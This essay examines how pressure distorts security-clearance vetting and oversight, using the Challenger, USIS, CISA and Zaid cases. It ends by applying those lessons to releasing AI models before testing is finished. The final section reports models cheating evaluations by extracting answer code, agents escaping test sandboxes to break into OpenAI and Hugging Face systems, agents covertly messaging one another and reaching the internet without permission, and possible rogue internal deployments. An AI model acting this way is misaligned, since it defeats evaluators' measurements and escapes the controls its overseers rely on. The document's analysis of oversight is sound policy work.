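An auditor can compare the original finding with each later summary of it and note what changed. One mild summary proves little, because busy people make mistakes. Honest mistakes should make summaries harsher than the finding about as often as they make them milder. Suppose an auditor finds 20 inaccurate summaries, 15 of them milder than the original. If errors in each direction were equally likely, 15 or more would be milder only about one time in 50.

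### Mitigations that follow the decision

Officials are supposed to identify the risk, propose conditions, and then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under pressure, they can instead decide to grant access first and then look for conditions that make the decision defensible. The resulting list of conditions may look the same either way.

USIS staff allegedly did something similar. They coded each report from 1 to 6 by risk and began by releasing the 6s unread, since these might involve only a records check. The codes probably did reduce the harm, and USIS could have openly proposed the same system to OPM as a way to use scarce reviewers. But managers had already decided to release unread reports, so staff used the codes only to choose which ones. When the 6s were not enough to meet the goal, staff moved on to the 5s and then the 4s.

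The content of a condition can show whether it or the decision came first. The engineer who hid a foreign loan had to report any contact with the lender, which is a poor safeguard on its own because it relies on the honesty of a man who has just lied about that lender. He was also barred from files about the lender's country, which is a better condition because other people can enforce it. An auditor should ask who was to enforce each condition, whether that person knew about it, and whether anyone had considered a condition and rejected it as inadequate. If no version of the conditions could have led to a refusal, they probably didn't influence the decision. The dates matter too. In Mandelson's case, the email recording his mitigations is dated the day after Robbins agreed to the clearance, although Collard had discussed ways to reduce the risks with him beforehand.

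### Exceptions that become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this process its usual name, the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found a damaged seal as early as 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for such damage, but they studied it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. They then treated each successful flight with a damaged seal as a reason to accept the next damaged seal.

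Using official records and interviews, Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed the agency's procedures for accepting risk and had not knowingly broken the rules, but that the risk they would accept had grown a little at a time. On the night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had in effect had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

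Pressure can reverse the burden of proof in vetting in the same way. An applicant with an unexplained foreign debt should not normally get access until someone explains it. A superior who asks the adjudicator what evidence she has that the applicant would ever betray anything is asking her to prove the risk, which she will almost never be able to do.

Vaughan studied one organisation, so her account cannot show how often such drift occurs. Her case also differs from vetting because the seals were similar from flight to flight, while a diplomat with relatives in Beijing has little in common with an adviser with debts in Manhattan. One safe clearance is therefore little evidence that the next will be safe. Vetting is also more exposed to drift in one respect, because a spy who has copied a file may leave no trace, whereas engineers could recover a scorched seal and measure it.

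The USIS case shows how quickly an exception can spread. Staff at first dumped cases only at the end of the day, but as the company's daily targets rose, they began doing it throughout the day.

Auditors should count exceptions each quarter and read the stated reasons. They should worry if the count rises while the reasons get shorter, or if the same sentence appears in file after file. Another warning sign is an argument from precedent, such as "we cleared two people like this last year and nothing happened." The Foreign Office had no comprehensive figures on its departures from UKSV's advice, so it was badly placed to notice whether they were becoming more common.

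### Penalties for those who object

An official who sees a colleague suffer for a refusal may avoid making one herself and leave no record of having done so. Newbold lost her role in reviewing files, and Otepka lost his career in security. A more recent case involves CISA, the US cyber agency.

In 2025 CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, sought access to a highly sensitive intelligence programme. A senior CISA official turned down his first request because he had no urgent need to know the information, according to a letter from Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three senior House Democrats. A second request was approved on condition that he pass a polygraph. He failed it in July, Nextgov's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) reported.

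On 1 August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, suspended the clearances of staff who had helped schedule or approve the test. In the suspension letters, DHS accused them of misleading Gottumukkala, according to Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). The House Democrats counted six career staff, and Nextgov counted at least five plus a contractor, so the two counts probably cover the same group.

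DHS gave a different account, telling Fox News that Gottumukkala "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph," that nobody had authorised the test, and that the discipline followed department policy. Politico's original report relied on 12 anonymous current and former officials. If staff had tricked the head of their agency into an unnecessary polygraph, suspending them would have been reasonable.

The staff were still suspended and on leave in February 2026, according to MeriTalk, but in March officials told Nextgov that DHS had closed the investigation and cleared them. By then they had been unable to do their normal jobs for about seven months. A failed polygraph of this kind normally leads to a review of the person's clearance. Nextgov's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026) reports that members of Congress said it was unclear whether anyone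 had begun one for Gottumukkala.

None of this proves that anyone meant to punish the staff for the result. But an exoneration after seven months does little to reassure the next official who has to schedule a polygraph for her own boss. An auditor should look for suspensions, transfers and lost duties in the months after an adverse finding, and check who ordered them. The auditor should also count refusals and written objections before and after a well-known penalty. If they fall sharply while the applicants stay much the same, the penalty has probably made other staff less willing to refuse or object.

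### Can officials feel pressure and still judge well?

Collard may well be right that the pressure over Mandelson did not affect his judgement. Surgeons and judges work under pressure every day, and a rule that assumed every telephone call corrupted the decision would discredit almost every urgent clearance. The failed replications of Staw's experiment also give Collard's claim some support, since most participants did not stick with a bad choice merely because they had made it.

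Each of the signs can also have an innocent explanation:

| What an auditor finds | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement came before the finding | The post could not stay empty | Whether the leader had a second candidate |
| Hurried cases had few follow-up enquiries | Staff hurried only the simple cases | Slower cases of the same difficulty |
| A summary was milder than the finding | One briefer was careless | Whether errors in other files lean the same way |
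| The conditions postdate the decision | An official wrote up an earlier discussion late | Notes or drafts from before the decision |
| Exceptions are rising | More applicants have foreign ties | Exceptions as a share of similar cases |
| An objector lost her duties | She broke a rule | How managers treated others who broke it |

A single case will seldom show whether pressure changed the judgement, but a large group of cases might. Suppose an auditor collects 200 borderline files, and the hiring office chased the vetting staff about 100 of them. Adjudicators approved 70 of those 100 and 50 of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. If each group had only ten files, a gap of seven approvals to five could easily be due to chance.

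Even the larger gap has an innocent explanation, because offices may chase hardest for their best candidates. The auditor could test this by removing names and any sign of who wanted the applicant from the files, then giving them to adjudicators in another agency. If they also approved about 70 in one group and 50 in the other, the calls probably made no difference. If they approved 50 in each group, about 20 people probably owed their clearance to the pressure, even though the original adjudicators might all sincerely believe they had judged each case on its merits.

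There is little research on remedies. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one. This is some evidence for separating vetting from hiring. Another popular idea is to judge decision-makers on how they decided rather than on the outcome, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed replication of the study behind it. Written reasons are still worth requiring because auditors need them, but they may do little to reduce bias in the decision.

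### Strict rules and the pressure on investigators

Another objection is that strict vetting would increase the pressure on investigators. If nobody could start work before a final decision, impatient ministers would push for quicker investigations, and the pressure would fall on junior staff whom no committee will question, as it reportedly fell on FBI agents in January 2025. A leader who can give an aide limited access immediately has less reason to rush the investigation.

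This is a good argument for keeping some form of interim clearance, but the USIS case only partly supports it. Agencies could grant interim clearances throughout the years of the alleged dumping, so having that option did not protect the reviews. The pressure came from revenue goals and a contract that paid by the case.

Interim clearances also don't shorten the queue of reports awaiting review. If reviewers can read 1,000 reports properly in a day and 1,100 arrive, 5,000 will be waiting after 50 working days. Interim clearances would let many of the applicants start work, but the reports would still be there and managers would still want them gone. The USIS employee who ran the dumping recognised this in September 2010, when he told his supervisors that "hire" or "dump" were the only two ways the review team could speed up.

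Interim access also moves some of the pressure to a later stage. Investigators get more time, but the adjudicator eventually has to decide whether to clear someone who has been useful for months, as Porter was. A minister who wants an aide to start early should therefore accept a fixed end date for the interim access and pay for enough investigators and adjudicators to meet it. Otherwise, someone will still have to choose later between disappointing the minister and skipping a check.

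## Reviewing an override afterwards

A department head who clears the man with the hidden loan has probably acted lawfully, even if the decision was unwise. The decision is hard for anyone outside the department to examine, because the file is secret and the power to decide belongs to the executive branch. Since 1988, American courts have mostly refused to consider whether a clearance decision was right. Congressional committees, inspectors general and whistleblowers can sometimes find out more, but they normally cannot reverse the decision.

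### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval facility in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident submarines. Because of his criminal record, the Navy refused him the clearance his job required, and he lost the job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases brought by dismissed civil servants. One of its officials ruled that the Navy had not shown its decision to be reasonable. The full Board reversed him, and an appeals court then held that the Board did have authority to review the Navy's reasons.

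In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered only whether the civil service statutes allowed the Merit Systems Protection Board to review the substance of a security clearance denial. It ruled five to three that they did not.

The majority started from the president's constitutional authority to control access to national security information. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the government grants one only when access is clearly consistent with national security. An official therefore has to predict what a person might do in future, perhaps under pressure. The majority thought that an outside body without expertise could not sensibly decide how much risk to accept. The Board's standard of proof was also a poor fit, because it requires an agency to show that its case is more likely right than wrong, whereas an adjudicator can refuse a clearance over a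 doubt that falls well short of that.

A general legal presumption that people can appeal against official decisions unless a statute prevents it favoured Egan's side. The majority accepted the presumption but held that it "runs aground" on national security, in a passage quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. It said Congress would have to provide for such an appeal specifically. Justice Byron White disagreed, arguing in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the existing statutes already protected sensitive information while giving employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

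The decision still allowed the Board to check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether officials had followed the proper procedures. The government's lawyer had told the U.S. Supreme Court that reviewing procedure but not substance was the most plausible reading of the statute. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) noted that officials and scholars often cite the case for broad and even unchecked presidential power, although it began as a dispute over what Congress had intended.

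Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to claims that do not involve the Board. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the main rulings of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| What the person challenged | Case | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the vetting process that allegedly violated privacy and the right against self-incrimination | Greenberg, 1993 | Yes |
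| A refusal of clearance that allegedly broke employment discrimination law | Ryan, 1999 | No |
| An agency's view of how much risk was acceptable | Oryszak, 2009 | No |
| A colleague's report, allegedly known to be false, that triggered a security review | Rattigan, 2012 | Yes |
| The reasons for a revocation, on constitutional grounds | Lee, 2024 | No |

The court can therefore examine how officials reached a decision but not whether they judged the person correctly.

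All these people complained that the government had treated them too harshly. Hardly anyone could sue over a clearance granted too generously. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of her own. The adjudicator whose advice the department head rejected has lost no legal right, and a citizen who worries about leaks shares that worry with everybody else. If the man with the hidden loan later sold an informant's name, the informant would have suffered an injury, but he would have to discover the leak, trace it to the clearance, and then ask a judge to second-guess the kind of prediction that Egan placed beyond judicial review.

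### Presidents who take access away

A leader can also override the vetting system by revoking the clearance of someone adjudicators had approved. An ordinary revocation starts with derogatory information and gives the holder the same rights of reply and appeal as a refused applicant. President Trump's revocations since 2018 have mostly started with his own decision.

| Date | Who lost access | Stated reason |
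|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | John Brennan, a former CIA director | Erratic conduct |
| January 2025 | The surviving signers of a letter by 51 former intelligence officials, and John Bolton, a former national security adviser | Interference in the 2020 election; for Bolton, disclosures in a memoir |
| March 2025 | Mark Zaid and 14 other named people, along with the rest of Joe Biden's family | Access "no longer in the national interest" |
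| August 2025 | 37 current and former national security officials | Politicising or leaking intelligence |

Brennan was a persistent critic of Trump. Press reports in 2019 said the White House had never done the paperwork to carry out his revocation. The March 2025 list included Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Antony Blinken, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Some of the 37 officials had worked on the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

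The 51 former officials had written in October 2020 that the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter looked like a Russian operation. They admitted that they had no evidence of Russian involvement, and the laptop turned out to be genuine. It is fair to criticize them for using the prestige of their old jobs to cast doubt on a true story shortly before an election. But an adjudicator has to judge whether someone can be trusted with secrets, and a mistaken public letter is poor evidence that they can't be. The CIA had reviewed the text before publication and found nothing classified in it.

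These revocations probably protected few secrets. Even with a clearance, a retired official can read a document only if an agency decides that he needs it, so an agency that had lost confidence in Brennan could have stopped showing him documents. Losing a clearance does much more harm to someone who needs it to earn a living, such as a contractor or a lawyer with clients in the intelligence agencies.

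### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

Zaid is a Washington lawyer who had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to the president's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested that someone should sue him, perhaps for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. The memorandum naming him followed on 22 March.

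In *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, Zaid (2025) asked the court to undo the revocation. He claimed the government had punished him for protected speech, denied him due process, and deprived his clients of their chosen lawyer. He also argued that the agencies had broken their own rules, that "national interest" was too vague a standard, and that the memorandum amounted to a bill of attainder, an act that punishes a named person without trial.

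The government relied on Egan, but it hurt its case by conceding that the agencies had given Zaid none of the usual process. Judge Ali reasoned that Zaid was asking whether dislike of his clients allowed the government to deny him the individual assessment it gave other people, not whether a lawyer could be trusted with secrets. No official had assessed him, and the memorandum did not mention national security. On the evidence so far, Ali found that Zaid's work for those clients was the only reason for the revocation.

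On 23 December 2025 Ali granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, because he thought Zaid was likely to win on free speech, due process and the right to counsel. He allowed the other claims to continue. The due process ruling depended partly on publicity. Ali agreed with the government that a revocation does not by itself damage someone's reputation, but the Director of National Intelligence had announced this one on social media and accused the people concerned of having "abused public trust for political purposes." It would be harder to challenge a president on this ground for revoking a clearance quietly.

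The injunction covers only Zaid among the people on the list, and it allows the agencies to revoke his clearance again for independent reasons if they use the ordinary process. The government said it would obey the injunction while it appealed but left open the possibility of revoking his clearance again (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

Three D.C. Circuit judges heard the appeal on 14 May 2026. They heard it alongside the government's appeals against four law firms that had won in the lower court after Trump targeted their lawyers' clearances too, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The government's lawyer focused on the president's authority to control clearances and argued that courts have no authority to review those decisions, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported.

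Judge Neomi Rao asked Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, what would happen if a president first repealed the executive orders on clearance procedure and then revoked one person's clearance. Lowell replied that courts could still examine how the president had acted (Law&Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*). Such a repeal would badly weaken the claim that agencies broke their own rules, because those rules would no longer exist. It would do less damage to the free speech claim, which does not depend on an executive order.

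Bloomberg Government reported that the government made little progress at the hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed the case as ongoing in July, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

### Admitting a friend and excluding a critic

The same presidential authority lies behind both kinds of override, but the power to admit anyone does not imply the power to exclude anyone. A city with no duty to hire another gardener still may not reject an applicant because of her religion. Similarly, Zaid can have no right to a clearance and still have a right not to lose it as punishment for representing whistleblowers.

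A judge who looks for a forbidden motive may end up reviewing the substance of the decision. Rao stressed that precedent bars courts from reviewing the substance of a revocation. If a president says he distrusts a lawyer, a court can hardly decide whether he means it without asking whether the distrust is reasonable. Ali avoided this problem because the government had made no security assessment of Zaid.

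Frank Kendall's case could be much harder. Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary, lost his clearance in August 2026 after the Pentagon alleged that he had shared classified information about Air Force One with a news outlet. He denies it and has hired Zaid to sue, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Leaking secrets is an obvious ground for revocation. If the allegation is a pretext, Kendall will struggle to show it without a judge having to assess what he disclosed and how dangerous it was.

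The current law therefore gives a retaliating official an incentive to be discreet, because an official who retaliates quietly through the ordinary process may be safer from the courts than a president who does so openly. In April 2026 another appeals court rejected a claim by a former Homeland Security employee who said that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. The court held that Egan limited its review, as Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported. Like Zaid, he alleged retaliation, but his name was not on a published list.

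The law also does far more to check revenge than favouritism. Zaid could get a hearing within weeks of suing, but a clearance granted to a president's unsuitable friend would probably never reach a judge. Yet the friend's clearance might be the greater security risk, since it could expose many secrets, while nobody has identified a secret that was protected by excluding Zaid. Courts protect people's rights, so any check on reckless admissions has to come from elsewhere.

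### What Congress can find out

A congressional committee can investigate without showing an injury. It can ask why someone has access, hold hearings, and issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. But the majority party normally controls subpoenas, so Connolly, as the senior member of the minority, could only write a letter asking for the names on the White House list of January 2025.

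Even a House majority can struggle to get information about an override. When the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Carl Kline in 2019 over Newbold's complaints, the White House at first told him not to appear. When he eventually did, he did not have permission to discuss individual files. The House can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but federal prosecutors, who work for the president, decide whether to bring charges. The House can also sue, but that takes time. In April 2019 another House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, the former White House counsel, about a different matter. He did not answer its questions until June 2021, after the president he had served had left office.

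Congress tried compulsory reporting in the SECRET Act (Securely Expediting Clearances Through Reporting Transparency Act) of May 2018. It required regular reports on the backlog of investigations and, within 90 days, an explanation of how the government investigated White House staff and adjudicated their clearances. The government has since published a great deal about the backlog. The explanation was due in August 2018, but in February 2019 the White House was still arguing that Kelly's memo would do instead. No full public account appears to have followed.

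The act's disclosure requirement was also too limited to reveal overrides. It required only a description of the process, so the White House could have complied fully without disclosing that Kline had ever overruled his staff. A better law would require annual counts of how many refusals adjudicators recommended and how many their superiors reversed. Neither count would identify an applicant. The House of Commons obtained much more information about Mandelson, but only for one appointment and only after that appointment had failed.

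### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general investigates fraud and misconduct inside a government agency. Inspectors general hold clearances and can read files that the agency would not release to the press, so they are well placed to compare an adjudicator's finding with the reasons for overruling it. They can publish their conclusions and recommend changes, but they cannot restore or cancel a clearance.

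The White House, where the most prominent American overrides have happened, has no inspector general of its own. Presidents can also dismiss the inspectors general of most large agencies. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law required. A judge later found that he had acted unlawfully in removing eight who sued, but did not reinstate them. Their successors can still investigate clearances, but they have reason to be careful about investigating people the president favours, since he could dismiss them too.

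Inspectors general often depend on employees to tell them where to look. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 statute forbid officials from revoking an employee's clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, such as reporting lawbreaking or abuse of authority to an inspector general. The employee can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision, and the statute does not let her sue the agency.

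These protections are poorly suited to overrides because they cover reports of serious wrongdoing, and an override is usually lawful. An adjudicator who reports that her superior cleared a risky applicant without giving reasons may be describing only poor judgement, and the law may not protect her for that. If the rules required written reasons, she would have a stronger claim to protection because she could report that he had broken the rules.

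A whistleblower may also need a lawyer who is cleared to read the file. After his clearance was revoked, Zaid could no longer see a classified complaint he had helped a client submit, and he had to turn away new clients. Revoking the clearance of a lawyer like him weakens a check on the government even if whistleblowers keep theirs.

### The case for leaving presidents free

Presidents have good reasons to want wide discretion over access. Voters chose the president and can remove his party from office, while an adjudicator is not accountable to anyone outside the government. A president may need to give an expert access quickly during a crisis, or to cut off a suspected spy before anyone has prepared a statement of reasons. Explaining a revocation in open court could reveal how the government learned of the danger. The Justice Department made a constitutional argument for this discretion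 in its appeal against Zaid, saying that access to secrets was a matter for the executive branch and that judges should not second-guess its decisions (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026)).

The point about speed is convincing for temporary decisions. Making the president wait for a hearing before suspending access would be dangerous, because a spy could learn secrets in the meantime and that harm cannot be undone. An adviser excluded by mistake can return the next week. The argument from elections is weaker, because voters cannot judge an override they never hear about. Nearly everything the public knows about Kushner's clearance came from leaks and from Newbold.

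None of these reasons rules out a written record. American law already requires one for covert action, which is at least as secret and often more urgent. The president must approve each operation in a written finding. If there is no time to write one first, someone must record the decision when it is made and turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. The president must also report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases to a few congressional leaders. Presidents of both parties have worked under this system for decades.

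A similar rule for clearances could require the president, or whoever acts for him, to sign a one-page record like the satellite engineer's within 48 hours of any override. The intelligence committees could read the record in a secure room, but the override would not need their consent. Congress may have to pass the rule over the objection that it intrudes on the president's constitutional authority. Egan does not settle whether it does, because the majority left room for Congress to legislate.

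A president could still give a false reason on the page, but a false reason is easier to investigate than a missing one, and someone would have to sign it. If the page for a critic cited a leak, an inspector general could check whether the leak had happened. The committees could compare a page that described a friend's dozen foreign debts as minor with the adjudicator's report.

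## Putting an AI system to use before testing is finished

A signed record of an override makes sense only if somebody has finished judging the applicant. AI developers more often face the embassy's problem with its translator. They want to use a capable system now, but its evaluation (the testing of its abilities and behaviour) is incomplete.

Suppose Doyle's sanctions unit wants an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, to search its files and draft notices to banks. The developer's early tests found nothing alarming, but outside testers need another month. If the unit connects the agent to its files this week, it will be granting access on partial evidence, much as an agency does with an interim clearance. The parallel holds only if the remaining tests could still change the decision. Releasing a system against evaluators' advice is closer to an override.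 The agent may also get more authority than the translator, who mainly reads, because it can run programs, send messages and change files.

### How long outside testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for a newer model, o3, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* put it. (Press accounts of GPT-4o's launch in 2024 had already described about a week of hurried safety tests.)

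METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 before its release. It said it tested the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also quotes METR's view that testing abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

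The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers often get far less, citing about a week for two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR had longer to test GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Time for outside testers |
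|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, according to press reports |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About a week |

Testing time therefore hasn't fallen steadily, and METR had four weeks with GPT-5, the same as the European figure. The comparison with GPT-4's six months may also exaggerate how much testing has been lost, because automated tests now do in hours what once took people weeks. But Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious faults, since they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They also note that a developer may change the model so much during a long test that the results no longer describe what it releases.

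METR's main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June 2026 was that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. More time would not have solved this. METR estimates how long a software task, measured in skilled human working time, a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 when it counted it as success, and 71, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying largely on scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests less on METR's own test than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

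OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public facts.

Governments can shorten outside testing too. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that usually tests such models before release, reportedly did not get them. According to press reports described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House had asked both companies to wait until American officials finished their own tests before sharing the models with AISI. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses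 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI could not have run all its tests anyway, because it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own.

Safety reports sometimes arrive late as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which documents the model's safety, until April. It had called the first version "experimental", which is roughly the developer's equivalent of "interim". OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model, then revised it on 9 and 22 September. The revisions corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings, and added detail on the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI was right to correct the card openly, but customers who chose Astra in the first week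 had read a less cautious version.

### Use inside the company

Outside testers often get access to a model only shortly before the public does, when the developer's own staff may already have used it for weeks. Developers have a strong incentive to start early. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work.

METR (2025) warned after testing GPT-4.5 that tests before public release do not address the risks from a developer's own use of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the same criticism of tests on the finished version in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It notes that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before those tests, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.

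Anthropic reports that until 2026 its staff could use a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check because the model's abilities had grown so much. During the check, only a small group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen sets of tests. They tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

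That April, Anthropic reported in the model's system card that the 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The check had not put enough pressure on the model during long tasks, and some of the worst behaviour was too rare to show up. Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it with later models.

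OpenAI tightened its internal rules after a more serious failure. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one it never intended to release, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public systems. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI was evaluating these agents and had not put them to work, but it had given them enough computing power and network access to harm another company before it understood how they would behave.

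For Astra, OpenAI introduced tests that a model must pass before internal use, as well as an initial period of restricted access. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new safeguards, so some work had evidently begun without them.

These problems extend beyond one company. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026) that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

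### Stronger models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

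OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and neither company has published the tests they described, so outsiders can't tell how severe the problem is. Staff certainly work with models the public can't use. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

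Anthropic's reply also identifies the weakness in the internal-only plan. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the model still works beside the developer's source code, security systems and next generation of models. It has few users but great authority, like an aide who reads the president's intelligence. If outside tests happen only before a public release, a model kept internal may never be tested by outsiders, much as an aide could keep interim access by never filing the form.

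### Applying the rules for interim clearances

**Preliminary checks.** Anthropic's 24-hour check is roughly equivalent to reading an applicant's form before letting her start. It costs one day, so it should be among the last things that a hurried developer drops. But it can't reveal much about rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its responses, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is

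(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of responses, a tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one response in 10,000, and clearly dishonest behaviour from earlier versions in fewer than one in 500,000. At exactly those rates, a tester would need about 30,000 responses to catch the first and 1.5 million to catch the second. A well-equipped team might collect 30,000 responses in a day, but 1.5 million would be much harder, and the responses would have to come from tasks as long and varied as real work.

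Limited scope is the interim safeguard that developers already apply most. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this limit. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists similar restricted programmes at OpenAI and Google.

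Such programmes control who uses the model, which protects well against criminals but less well against the model's own faults. An honest partner can still connect it to a production system and let it delete something. Anthropic urged its partners to be careful about running Mythos Preview unmonitored where it could do significant harm. Interim access under Executive Order 12968 covers only named categories of information, and an AI system needs a similar list of what it may read and do. For example, the sanctions unit could let its agent read closed cases and draft notices but give it no means of sending them.

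Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have set a date when internal or partner access ends unless specified tests are finished. Without one, access continues by default, as it did for Porter, while people come to depend on it. The sanctions unit could give its agent 30 days and extend that only if someone has read the outside testers' results and found nothing serious. A developer could do the same for its own staff. The limit would be easy to enforce on a system that runs on the developer's computers, though the staff whose work stopped would complain loudly.

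In late May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team saw agents that were supposed to work separately leaving one another messages. It also saw some agents reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff began closing the gaps they knew about, and OpenAI then resumed the tests. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the messages were. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first saw this behaviour.

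The FBI's first report on Porter similarly reached the White House without anyone suspending his access. In both cases somebody had the information, but no rule required a suspension. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. Its monitors for Astra now alert people who can halt the work. A developer could go further by deciding in advance that certain findings, such as unauthorised internet access, will automatically suspend a model. Staff would then have to justify restarting it rather than stopping it.

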